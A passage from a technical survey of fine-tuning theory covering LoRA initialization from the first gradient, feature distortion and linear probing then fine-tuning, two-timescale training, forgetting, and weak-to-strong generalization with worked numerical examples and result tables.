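Both teachers compute (2x₁ + x₂)², and both changes have rank one and the same norm, but the shift directions have an overlap of only 0.6. A student could fit the labels perfectly with either change and could not tell from any amount of data which one the teacher used. Recovering u is therefore the wrong test of success, though it would still make sense to test for recovery of (2, 1), the direction the output depends on.

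Such ambiguity may be rare. In simulations with 100 ReLU neurons and 1,000 dimensions, the overlap with u rose in much the same way even when part of u lay in the span of the inherited features. But we have no proof for this case, which seems more realistic because a new task will often combine something new with something the base model already represents.

### What the first full gradient reveals

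For ReLU neurons, one can often find u without an iterative search. The product of x and the base model's error, f*(x) − f(x; θ0), averaged over inputs, equals ½ξ(λ·c)u. Dayi and Chen note that this average gives u directly unless λ·c is zero, in which case the average vanishes and it is unclear what to do.

Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) build the LoRA-One algorithm on a similar idea in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*. They consider it unrealistic to restrict the rank to one and train only one factor, so they allow higher ranks and train both factors. Their simplest model is linear, with many outputs and noiseless labels. The fine-tuning task requires changing the weights by an unknown low-rank matrix Δ.

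If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix at the base model is approximately Δ, so a single gradient computed on enough examples is nearly enough to recover Δ. More precisely, the negative gradient is Δ multiplied by the covariance matrix of the inputs, so uneven variation distorts it. Suppose the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the inputs have variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The gradient then points along (5.4, 0.8), whose overlap with the target is only 0.71.

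#### How LoRA's factors align with it

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size, called its singular value. Suppose the first gradient has singular values 5, 1 and 0.5. The best rank-one approximation keeps only the largest part. By the formula used in *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026), this approximation retains 25/26.25, or about 95%, of the squared norm.

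Ordinary LoRA finds these parts gradually. Since B starts at zero, A has no gradient at first, and the first step changes only B. In the linear model, that step gives B only output directions that appear in the first gradient, and Zhang and colleagues prove that B never leaves them. A starts with random input directions and has to turn. While BA is still small, the component of A along an input direction with singular value σ grows in proportion to cosh(σt), where t is the number of steps times the step size:

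| Singular value | Share of squared norm | Growth of A's component by t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.2% | 74-fold |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.1-fold |

The components of A along all other input directions do not change. With 1,000 dimensions, their combined size is initially about 32 times that of any single component, so the useful components have to outgrow them. The time this takes increases with the logarithm of the dimension d.

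The weakest part is the hardest to recover, because the formula holds only while BA is small. By the time the weakest component has grown 32-fold, the formula predicts that the strongest has grown more than 10¹⁷-fold. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues therefore requires extremely small starting weights. When the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is 10, as here, they must be of order d⁻⁸ or smaller, which is 10⁻²⁴ for 1,000 dimensions. Nobody trains LoRA from weights that small, so the proof explains the direction of the effect but not how closely A aligns in practice.

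A low-rank approximation can also keep most of the gradient's squared norm and still lose the target feature. If the new task depended on a rare distinction that produced only the part of size 0.5, a rank-one approximation would keep 95% of the squared norm but lose that distinction.

#### Starting from the gradient

LoRA-One skips the alignment phase. It computes one full gradient before training, takes its singular value decomposition, and builds the starting A and B from the r largest singular components. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the linear model with enough data, the starting BA differs from Δ by at most half of Δ's smallest non-zero singular value.

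Ordinary gradient descent can still be slow from there. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the cube of the ratio of singular values, a factor of 1,000 in the example. They remove this dependence with a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient of each factor so that training fits weak parts about as fast as strong ones. They extend the result to ReLU neurons if Δ is small and orthogonal to the inherited features, a condition much like the one in Dayi and Chen's theorems.

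They then fine-tuned T5-base, an older language model, on five classification tasks. At rank 8 the accuracies were:

| Task | Training examples | Plain LoRA | LoRA-One | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 85.3% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 105,000 | 93.0% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 94.0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 72.8% | 81.1% | 80.7% |
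| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 68.4% | 86.8% | 84.6% |

The gains are large only on the two small datasets. On CoLA, a single full gradient step with no further training raised accuracy from 59.0% to 73.0%, as high as a whole run of plain LoRA. With Llama 2-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, LoRA-One raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 46.9% to 53.8%, and the share of programming problems solved from 15.7% to 21.0%. LoRA-GA, an earlier method that also starts from the first gradient, reached 53.6% and 20.5%, so most of this improvement doesn't depend on the details of LoRA-One.

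A badly tuned baseline may also explain some of the gap. Plain LoRA's accuracy on CoLA fell from 72.8% to 69.5% as its rank rose from 8 to 128. A higher rank should not reduce what the model can learn, so the learning rate may not have suited the higher rank. An unsuitable learning rate also affected the early experiments on subliminal learning.

The first gradient describes the loss only near the pretrained weights. To test how much this matters, He and Fan compared two versions of their method on Llama-3.1-8B. One averaged the gradients of 64 batches at the pretrained weights. The other averaged the gradients over 64 temporary training steps, then restored the original weights before starting LoRA. On GSM8K, the first version scored 72.1% and the second 73.9%, compared with 67.8% for plain LoRA. On programming problems, the difference between the two versions was within the noise. The gradient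 at the pretrained weights therefore seems to provide much of the useful direction, but not all of it.

### How large the random start should be

Xu and colleagues analyse the scale of the random initialization in a two-layer linear network with LoRA applied to both layers. Pretraining has fitted one target matrix exactly, and the new target differs from it by a rank-one matrix. Unlike Dayi and Chen, they assume this change lies along directions the pretrained matrix already contains.

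Training again starts with an alignment phase, in which the LoRA factors turn towards the required direction and grow away from zero. The loss then falls exponentially. The alignment rate is the size of the required change multiplied by the other layer's singular value for that direction, which measures how strongly that layer already passes the direction on. For a change of size 5, the factors grow at rate 10 if the singular value is 2, but only at rate 1 if it is 0.2. Pretraining can therefore speed up a change by increasing this singular value.

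The loss is guaranteed to fall only to a level that depends on the starting scale α. A smaller α gives the factors more time to align before they become large, which lowers the final loss. The extra training time grows only with log(1/α). Starting the factors in the correct singular directions removes this limit, but computing those directions requires the new target matrix, which is known in this model but not in most real tasks. Xu and colleagues construct cases where choosing the directions from the pretrained weights alone fails.

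In their test on a ResNet-50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, initializing LoRA with smaller weights lowered both training and evaluation loss on CIFAR-10. They applied LoRA only to the final layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether LoRA in earlier layers can find a feature that the network lacked.

### When the starting subspace matters

If LoRA's matrix A kept its random starting directions throughout training, LoRA would be severely limited in what it could find. In BERT-base, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations, eight random directions capture about 1% of the squared length of any given target feature, so their best combination would have an overlap of only about 0.1 with that feature.

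Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) argue in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* that this restriction matters most when labelled examples are scarce. The gradient of A is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so A changes slowly. In their classification runs, the norm of A stayed within 5% of its starting value during the first few epochs. The first update to B can use only the part of the input that lies along A's directions. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the squared size of B's first gradient is proportional to the squared differences between class averages, measured only along those directions.

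Their method, PivotLoRA, starts A from the directions along which the base model's activations vary most on the training examples. After three epochs it replaces the rows of A with perpendicular ones of length 1 that span the same directions, and adjusts B so that the model's outputs do not change. Subedi and colleagues compared it with plain LoRA at different amounts of data:

| Model and training examples | Mean gain over plain LoRA (points) | Settings won |
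|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 16 to 64 | 6.9 | 18 of 18 |
| BERT-base, 128 or 256 | 3.2 | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-base, full datasets | 0.4 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama 2 and 3.1 classification, 64 | 3.8 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 2 and 3.1 classification, 256 | 0.4 | 2 of 5 |

PivotLoRA also changes the learning rates, so the researchers ran a control with 64 examples. On the news-classification task AG News, a random A with the same learning rates reached 44% accuracy, while the chosen directions reached 75% without the later adjustment of A. The choice of directions therefore accounts for much of the gain. Tuning the learning rates narrowed some of PivotLoRA's leads, but PivotLoRA stayed ahead on average over three tasks.

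In the small-data settings, LoRA-One beat plain LoRA in only 6 of 30 cases. Its theory assumes more examples than dimensions, so these results don't contradict it. With 64 examples in 768 dimensions, the measured covariance of the inputs is far from uniform, so even in a linear model the first gradient can be a poor estimate of the required weight change. The comparison also gave most methods the same base learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

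Even when data is scarce, the starting directions are useful only if they contain something relevant to the task. Subedi and colleagues measure this relevance as the share of the squared differences between class averages that the chosen directions capture. This share was 84% on the best-matched task, and across seven tasks it correlated at 0.93 with PivotLoRA's gain over plain LoRA. Seven tasks is a small sample, and the measure can't predict the gain for open-ended text because it needs class labels. When Subedi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 64 or 256 examples to write summaries, the gain was at most 0.3 points on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, even though there were fewer examples than dimensions.

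## Learning a missing feature without damaging the others

If a base model lacks the target feature, fine-tuning has to change its hidden weights, and the same gradient steps can also change features the model already had. This can happen even when the model already has the target feature. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and called the effect feature distortion.

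### How training on some inputs spoils others

Kumar and colleagues study a linear network f(x) = v·(Bx), in which the hidden matrix B computes a few features and the output layer v combines them. Each training example adds multiples of its own input x to the rows of B, so the features change only along directions that occur in the new data. An input perpendicular to all the training inputs keeps its old features. But training also adapts the output layer to the changed features, and the same output layer is then applied to inputs unlike the training data, whose features are still the old ones.

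A model with two inputs and one feature, f = v(b·x), is enough to show the problem. Let the correct output be x₁ + x₂. The inherited feature b = (1, 1) is then already correct, so only v needs to change, from 0 to 1. The single training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1.

Gradient flow changes v at the rate b₁r and b₁ at the rate vr, where r = 1 − vb₁ is the error, so b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. It never changes b₂, because the training input's second coordinate is zero. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, which requires v²(1 + v²) = 1, so v ≈ 0.786 and b ≈ (1.272, 1). The network then gets (1, 0) right but predicts 0.786 on (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1. Linear probing keeps b fixed and ends at v = 1, so it gets both inputs right.

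Stopping earlier doesn't help, because v rises steadily towards 0.786 and the prediction on (0, 1) is best when training ends. The outcome depends on where the output layer starts. If it started at v = 2, training would end at v ≈ 1.817 and the prediction on (0, 1) would overshoot instead.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the inherited features are good and the training inputs leave enough directions uncovered, the fine-tuned network's error on inputs from those directions stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound grows with the distance between the starting output layer and the right one. On inputs like the training data, fine-tuning instead does better than linear probing if the inherited features are slightly wrong, because only fine-tuning can correct them there.

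They tested this on ten pairs of image datasets in which the test images differed from the training images, for instance photographs and paintings after training on sketches. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy on images like the training data | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

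Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were new test sets designed to closely match the originals. Overfitting in the last epochs doesn't explain the gap. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted images, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

### Fitting the output layer first

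The last row of the table shows LP-FT, a two-step method that trains the output layer alone, then trains all the weights from there. In the small example, the first step sets v = 1, which brings the error to zero, so the second step changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT avoids distortion when the inherited features are perfect, but in that case linear probing alone is enough. For imperfect features they have only experiments, in which LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did.

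Tomihari and Sato (2024) found in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* that the size of the output weights is a second reason why the features move less. Let φ(x) be the activations that enter the output layer and V the matrix of output weights. Fine-tuning can change the output by changing V or by changing φ, and the tangent kernel splits into one part for each. The part for φ contains V twice, because errors pass back through V to reach the hidden weights and the changed features pass forward through V to reach the output. Doubling V doubles the feature change that a given error causes but quadruples the resulting change in the output. The features then need to move only half as far to change the output by a fixed amount.

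Linear probing makes V large because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments with RoBERTa-base, probing raised the norm of the output weights from 0.78 to 31 on RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The features then moved by 4.7 during fine-tuning, compared with 21.6 without probing. By the argument above, making the output weights 40 times as large should make the feature changes 40 times smaller for the same change in output. The measured reduction was less than fivefold, so the argument explains the direction of the effect but not its size. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the output weights by hand before fine-tuning, larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes.

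Large output weights also make a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant, chosen on separate data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing any answers.

This analysis treats fine-tuning as one pass of lazy training. It can explain why inherited features change little, but it doesn't cover how a new one forms.

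### Why a fast output layer moves the small neuron first

One can also give the output layer a higher learning rate than the rest of the network throughout training, instead of training it first. If v learns ρ times as fast as b in the small example, the conserved quantity becomes b₁² − v²/ρ, and the final prediction on (0, 1) rises from 0.786 at ρ = 1 to 0.957 at ρ = 10 and 0.9995 at ρ = 1,000.

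Boursier and Flammarion study the limit of this two-timescale training, in which the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden weights. In their base model, the spare neuron of tiny length α must learn the one feature that the m inherited ReLU neurons lack. A fast output layer protects the inherited neurons, as in the linear example, but also makes the spare neuron turn much faster than they do.

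The gradient that turns a neuron aσ(w·x) is proportional to its output weight a. To turn through a given angle, the neuron has to move a distance proportional to its length. Its turning speed, for an error signal of a given size, is therefore proportional to a divided by the length of w. For m = 20 and α = 0.001, their formulas give these values at the start:

| Neuron | Length | Output weight | Relative turning speed |
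|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Spare, with an equally small output weight | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Spare, with the best output weight | 0.001 | about 43 | about 43,000 |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the spare neuron has no speed advantage, and every inherited neuron turns along with it. If the output layer is always refitted, the spare neuron's output weight immediately grows large enough to make up for its small length. As α shrinks, the ratio of the spare neuron's turning speed to that of the inherited neurons grows without limit. In that limit, the inherited directions stay fixed while the spare neuron turns toward the missing feature.

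The inherited neurons' output weights still change. Before the spare neuron has learned the missing feature, the best value for each of the 20 inherited output weights is about 1.04 rather than the correct value of 1. The extra weight lets the inherited neurons together approximate the missing neuron's average output but little else, so about 70% of its mean squared output remains as error. As the spare neuron aligns with the missing feature, the inherited output weights return to 1.

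### What the theorem requires

Boursier and Flammarion prove recovery for orthonormal teacher features, Gaussian inputs and exact labels, in the limit of vanishing α. If m is large enough, d is at least a constant times m², and n is at least a constant times d, then with high probability the spare neuron's overlap with the target approaches 1 exponentially fast. This happens after a delay proportional to m, because the spare neuron initially contributes only about 1/m of its final strength and so turns slowly.

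The n required for fine-tuning doesn't grow with m, whereas training from scratch requires n of order md. For m = 20 and d = 500, training from scratch has to determine 10,500 unknown numbers, while fine-tuning has to determine only the 500 in the missing direction.

The condition on d makes a bad starting direction for the spare neuron unlikely. The proof requires the neuron's initial projection onto the span of the inherited features to have size at most order 1/√m, and its initial overlap with the target to be no lower than about −1/m. For a random direction, the projection typically has size √(m/d) and the overlap has size about 1/√d, so both are small enough once d exceeds m² by a sufficient factor.

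A spare neuron that starts badly can end in a spurious minimum, a setting that no small change improves but that is not the target. Let H be the correlation between the spare neuron's output and the part of the labels that the inherited neurons cannot produce. With unlimited data and a refitted output layer, the error is a constant minus a multiple of H², so it is highest at H = 0. Because gradient flow never raises the error, a neuron that starts with a negative H cannot cross to the positive side, where the target is. It receives a negative output weight and settles somewhere else.

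For m = 20, the formula gives a negative H when the starting overlap with the target is below about −0.06. This happens for roughly one in twelve random starts when d = 500 and one in four when d = 100. Boursier and Flammarion do not locate the spurious minima. They suggest that several spare neurons would make it more likely that at least one starts well, but they haven't proved this.

### Five methods on the same task

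In their main experiment, Boursier and Flammarion dropped some of these assumptions. They drew the teacher's weights at random, so the features were neither orthogonal nor of equal length, and gave the output layer a learning rate 1,000 times that of the hidden layer rather than an infinite ratio. With m = 20, d = 500 and n = 4,000, they compared five ways of fine-tuning:

| Method | Missing feature | Inherited features | Test loss |
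|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Not learned | Unchanged | Stops falling early |
| Full fine-tuning | Not clearly learned | Distorted from the start | Rises as training overfits |
| LP-FT | Partly learned, late | Distorted about as much as in full fine-tuning | Low at first, then rises |
| Two-timescale training | Recovered | Almost unchanged | Low, but takes more epochs |
| Penalty on hidden-weight changes | Recovered | Little changed | Low, but takes more epochs |

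All the methods except linear probing brought the training loss close to zero, so their test losses differ because they found different solutions. A network trained from random weights also fitted the training data, but its test loss was too high to show on the plots.

LP-FT only delayed the distortion. After probing, the error from the missing feature remains. Once all the layers train at the same speed, every inherited neuron tilts towards the missing direction, because this reduces some of the error. The test loss of LP-FT was lowest at epoch 160, before the network had learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 the network had partly learned it, but the test loss was higher because the inherited features had moved. This doesn't contradict the results of Kumar and colleagues, whose theory of LP-FT assumes that no feature is missing.

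The distortion that caused this damage was small. The inherited neurons still had overlaps of about 0.997 with their original directions, a turn of about 4 degrees. For a ReLU neuron of length 1, a turn of this size causes a mean squared error of about 0.003. If the errors of 20 neurons added up, the total would be 0.06, a sixth of the error from leaving out the new feature. The total loss can therefore matter even when each feature's overlap is high.

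Boursier and Flammarion measured distortion by refitting the output layer to the old teacher's labels and recording the remaining error. Distortion differs from forgetting. A network that has learned the new task perfectly adds the new neuron's output to every prediction, including those for the old task, so without a refitted output layer it would fail the old task even if all the old features were intact.

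#### Penalising distance from the starting weights

The last method in the table, L2-SP, adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed it in 2018. It worked well in this experiment only because Boursier and Flammarion applied it to the hidden layer alone. When they penalised all the weights, performance fell substantially.

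The spare neuron's size explains the difference. If its length is 0.01, turning it to any direction adds at most 0.0004 to the squared-distance penalty, but its output weight then has to grow to about 100, which would add about 10,000 if it were also penalized. When the penalty covers both layers, the total is smaller if the neuron's length and output weight each grow to about 1, which adds about 2. Penalizing only the hidden layer adds almost no penalty for a new feature and still heavily penalizes changes to old ones. It could hinder tasks that require a modest correction to an inherited feature instead of a new one.

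In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small Transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the median model reached 89% accuracy on new questions of the kind it had trained on, and many models did this by reshaping their internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the internal representation, accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%. Models with a poor map learned less of the task, and models that still learned it tended to generalise better to questions that combined cities from separate regions. Such a penalty can therefore show whether a model already has the feature, but it can't add a missing one because it blocks the changes the model needs.

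### How idealised the starting weights are

Real pretraining would not leave perfect copies of the old features. Boursier and Flammarion justify the tiny spare neuron by noting that pretrained networks usually have more neurons than they need, and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, makes the unused ones small. In their simulations, giving the student 80 spare neurons instead of one changed little.

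To test this with real pretraining, they trained a network of 100 neurons for a million steps on a teacher with 20 features, then fine-tuned it on a task that combined ten of those features with a new one. Two-timescale training and the hidden-layer penalty again recovered the new feature with little distortion. Full fine-tuning distorted the old features, as did LP-FT to a lesser degree. Good performance now required 8,000 examples and more epochs.

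This result is for a two-layer network on Gaussian data, and the pretraining teacher had the kind of neurons the student could copy. A language model may have no unused neurons of this kind, or may spread one feature over many neurons. Either way, the difference in turning speeds would protect the other features less.

### Training only the small weights

If new features form in small neurons, one could freeze everything else. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) considers a teacher that gains one ReLU neuron after pretraining. It proves that gradient flow learns the new task when training only the student's smallest neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the new teacher neuron's. Freezing the other neurons preserves the old features. Choosing the neuron to train remains a practical problem, because the right sign depends on the unknown teacher.

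Their optimiser, NanoAdam, applies the idea to individual weights by updating only the smallest ones in the network and regularly reselecting them. In two-layer networks trained from small initial weights, each neuron's output weight and hidden weights have the same norm, so Zhou and colleagues treat small weights as a sign of a small neuron. In a deep network, small weights are a less reliable sign because a large neuron can contain many of them.

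They fine-tuned image models on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then on photographs of flowers. To measure damage to the features, they put back the CIFAR-10 output layer before testing the first task again:

| Model and optimiser | CIFAR-10 before flowers | Flowers | CIFAR-10 after flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, AdamW (standard) | 97.7% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| ResNet-101, NanoAdam | 96.3% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
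| ViT-Large, AdamW | 99.3% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| ViT-Large, NanoAdam | 99.4% | 98.1% | 99.4% |

The ResNet forgot much less with NanoAdam, but it also learned the flowers poorly with the standard optimiser, so unsuitable training settings may explain some of the difference. The large Vision Transformer hardly forgot anything with either optimiser. In one measurement, some of the 0.001% of weights with the largest gradients were not among the smallest 10% of weights, so freezing large weights may also prevent changes that the new task needs.

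### How much feature movement is best

The methods described so far are designed to keep the old features unchanged. Whether that is desirable depends on what the network learned in pretraining and how much new data there is. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses networks with infinitely many neurons, where one number sets the strength of feature learning during pretraining and another sets it during fine-tuning.

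In their simplest case, the source and target tasks are both linear, with overlap z between their directions. Pretraining on unlimited data amplifies the source direction by an amount χ and leaves the other directions available. Only the output layer then trains on the new task. With n = νd noiseless examples and ν below 1, their formula for the error simplifies to

(1 − ν)[1 − z² + z²/(1 + χν)²].

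Stronger feature learning in pretraining raises χ, which always helps if z is not zero. But in the extreme case, where only the source direction survives, the error is 1 − z² however many examples the new task provides:

| Examples | Overlap z | From scratch | Strong pretraining (χ = 10) | Only the source direction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.1d | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
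| 0.5d | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 0.5d | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

With χ = 10, pretraining helps even at an overlap of 0.3, whereas in the networks of Tahir and colleagues, fine-tuning all the layers at that overlap did worse than training from scratch. Here the output layer starts afresh, so the network keeps its pretrained features but not its old predictions.

When pretraining data is limited, pretraining amplifies chance patterns along with the true direction. If pretraining uses only d/4 examples and leaves a single direction, the error on a new task identical to the old one is typically 0.75, and no amount of fine-tuning data for the output layer can lower it. Lauditi and colleagues find that in this situation it is often better to let the features change again during fine-tuning.

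They also simulated nonlinear networks in which the features do change. Pretraining lowered the test loss when the source task was linear in a hidden direction and the target was the square of the same quantity. Stronger feature learning on the target sped up early progress but made the network forget more of the source task, and an intermediate strength worked best for the two tasks combined. Pretraining gave no benefit in the opposite order, from a fifth-order polynomial to a second-order one, even though the directions had an overlap of 0.8. Overlap between directions is therefore not enough for pretraining to help if the network has learned the wrong function of them.

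#### Forgetting can rise suddenly

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of feature learning, γ₀, between 0 (lazy) and 1 (rich) while networks learned a sequence of tasks. When a ResNet learned all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning always lowered the error. When it learned the classes in separate tasks, forgetting stayed low up to a certain γ₀ and then rose sharply. The average error across all tasks was lowest near γ₀ = 0.1.

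The best value was the same for narrow and wide networks, so one could find it in a small network and use it in a larger one. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only below the transition. A calculation for infinitely wide two-layer networks gave the same pattern, although it needed so much computation that it was limited to two tasks and 30 images. In that calculation, forgetting again depends on kernel overlap between the tasks, but the kernel now changes during training.

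The training settings may partly determine where the transition occurs. Graldi and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to γ₀², and they note that this increase may be too fast in the rich regime.

The learning rate can affect the features even if the final training loss is the same. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with a billion weights each and compared them at equal training loss. Higher learning rates rotated the internal activations further and damaged general abilities more. They trace this to individual steps, where the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the step size but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. For example, if the loss after a step of size s were (1 − s)², a step of 0.1 would lower it by 0.19 and a step of 0.5 by 0.75, so the larger step would cause about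 27% more rotation per unit of improvement. In a diagonal linear network, large steps also erased more of the pretrained coordinates that the new task didn't use than small steps did.

#### When similar tasks interfere

Similar tasks can tolerate more feature learning. When Graldi and colleagues made successive tasks more alike, forgetting rose sharply only at a higher γ₀, and the best γ₀ was also higher. When each task had many image classes, further feature learning could reduce forgetting, apparently because the first task had produced features that later tasks could reuse.

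But similarity does not prevent damage if the tasks use a shared feature in opposite ways. This is the worst case in the model from *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), in which an old feature is safe if it receives no gradient from the new task. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a related result for ordinary supervised training, that neurons representing a sufficiently similar old feature can turn to the new feature before the neurons meant for it do.

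## Recovering a feature from a weaker model's labels

Most of the results so far assume that the labels are correct apart from random noise. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model produces the labels, and its mistakes are systematic. A student that fits such labels perfectly only reproduces its teacher. It can do better only if training finds the target feature without also learning whatever causes the mistakes. (In this literature, "teacher" means the weak model, not the source of the correct labels.)

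### A small model in the place of a human supervisor

Developers align language models largely by training them on people's judgements of their answers. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, such as a million lines of complicated code, so this method may fail for models much more capable than their supervisors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogous problem they could test immediately, in which a small language model replaces the human supervisor.

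They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and collected its answers to new questions. They then fine-tuned a large base model on those answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

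The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but only about a quarter when the teacher was the smallest model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. The third kind of task, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, is the closest to alignment in practice. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on it.

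Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work when the right concept is already salient inside the student. The labels then only have to pick out a feature the student learned in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a stronger version of this hypothesis, in which fine-tuning itself makes concepts from pretraining more salient. That would explain why training all the weights worked better than linear probing.

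Some measurements fit this explanation. Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels, raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student.

But students did learn some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

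### How a student with fixed features can beat its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher even without pretraining or any change to its features. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two-layer networks in which only the output layer is trained and the hidden weights stay at their random starting values. The student is stronger only because it has more neurons.

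Suppose the true function f* has an average square of 1, and the teacher is the best fit that its neurons allow, with an average squared error of ε. The error of a best fit is uncorrelated with the fit itself, so the teacher's output must be

(1 − ε)f* + g,

where g is uncorrelated with f* and has an average square of ε(1 − ε). If ε = 0.1, the teacher computes 0.9f* plus a mistake of average square 0.09. A student that copies both parts has an error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, the same as the teacher. A student that learns only the first part has an error of 0.01, which is the teacher's error squared.

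Early stopping can separate f* from the teacher's mistake g. As in lazy fine-tuning, the student learns each pattern at a rate set by the pattern's eigenvalue. If f* is simple, its patterns have large eigenvalues, so the student learns it early. The mistake g lies mostly in complicated patterns near the limit of the teacher's capacity. These patterns have small eigenvalues, so the student learns g much later.

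Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can shrink as the teacher's error to the power 1.49 in ReLU networks, and to the power 2 in linear ones. They also proved that it can't shrink faster than the square of the teacher's error, even if pretraining chose the fixed features. In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette showed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that ReLU networks can reach the square too. Their target is a spherical harmonic, a pattern on the sphere with a fixed degree of complexity. For a target of degree 2 and a teacher with d³ neurons, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². They assumed an infinitely wide student and random features that behave like Gaussian variables. Simulations with up to 28 input dimensions closely matched their formulas.

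Targets that mix patterns of different degrees are harder to recover. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the target is mostly of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part that a teacher with d³ neurons can't represent. Early stopping can keep the student from copying the teacher's mistakes, but it can't recover the missing part, so even the best possible student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor. In another example, the teacher has d⁵ neurons and can learn both parts. But by the time the student has learned the small part, it has started to copy the teacher's mistakes on the large one, and its error is of order d⁻⁵ rather than d⁻⁶.

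The square is a limit on squared error, but a student with a large squared error can still classify well because only the sign of the output matters. If ε = 0.99, a student that computes 0.01f* has a squared error of 0.98 but the right sign everywhere. Wu and Sahai (2025) study a classification model in which the teacher's labels approach random guesses as the problem grows. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises well or ends up guessing too.

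#### Regularisation and inherited directions

A penalty on the student's weights can have a similar effect to early stopping. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. A student with a suitable penalty can remove part of the noise that the teacher fitted because its own penalty was too small. But if the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value, a student with the same kind of penalty cannot do better than the teacher.

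Pretraining can change this result by giving the student a direction it can use almost without penalty. In one of their settings, the teacher has 500 coordinates, 2,000 noisy examples and the best possible penalty, and the student trains on 2,000 further inputs labelled by the teacher. The formulas give the teacher an error of 0.24, excluding label noise. If the student's inherited direction matches the target exactly, a very strong penalty on everything else lowers the error to 0.056, again the square of the teacher's error. If the direction's overlap with the target is 0.8, the best penalty lowers the error only to about 0.21.

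*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student trained on weak labels can also have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning its error falls faster as the models and datasets grow.

### An easy feature from the teacher and a hard one from pretraining

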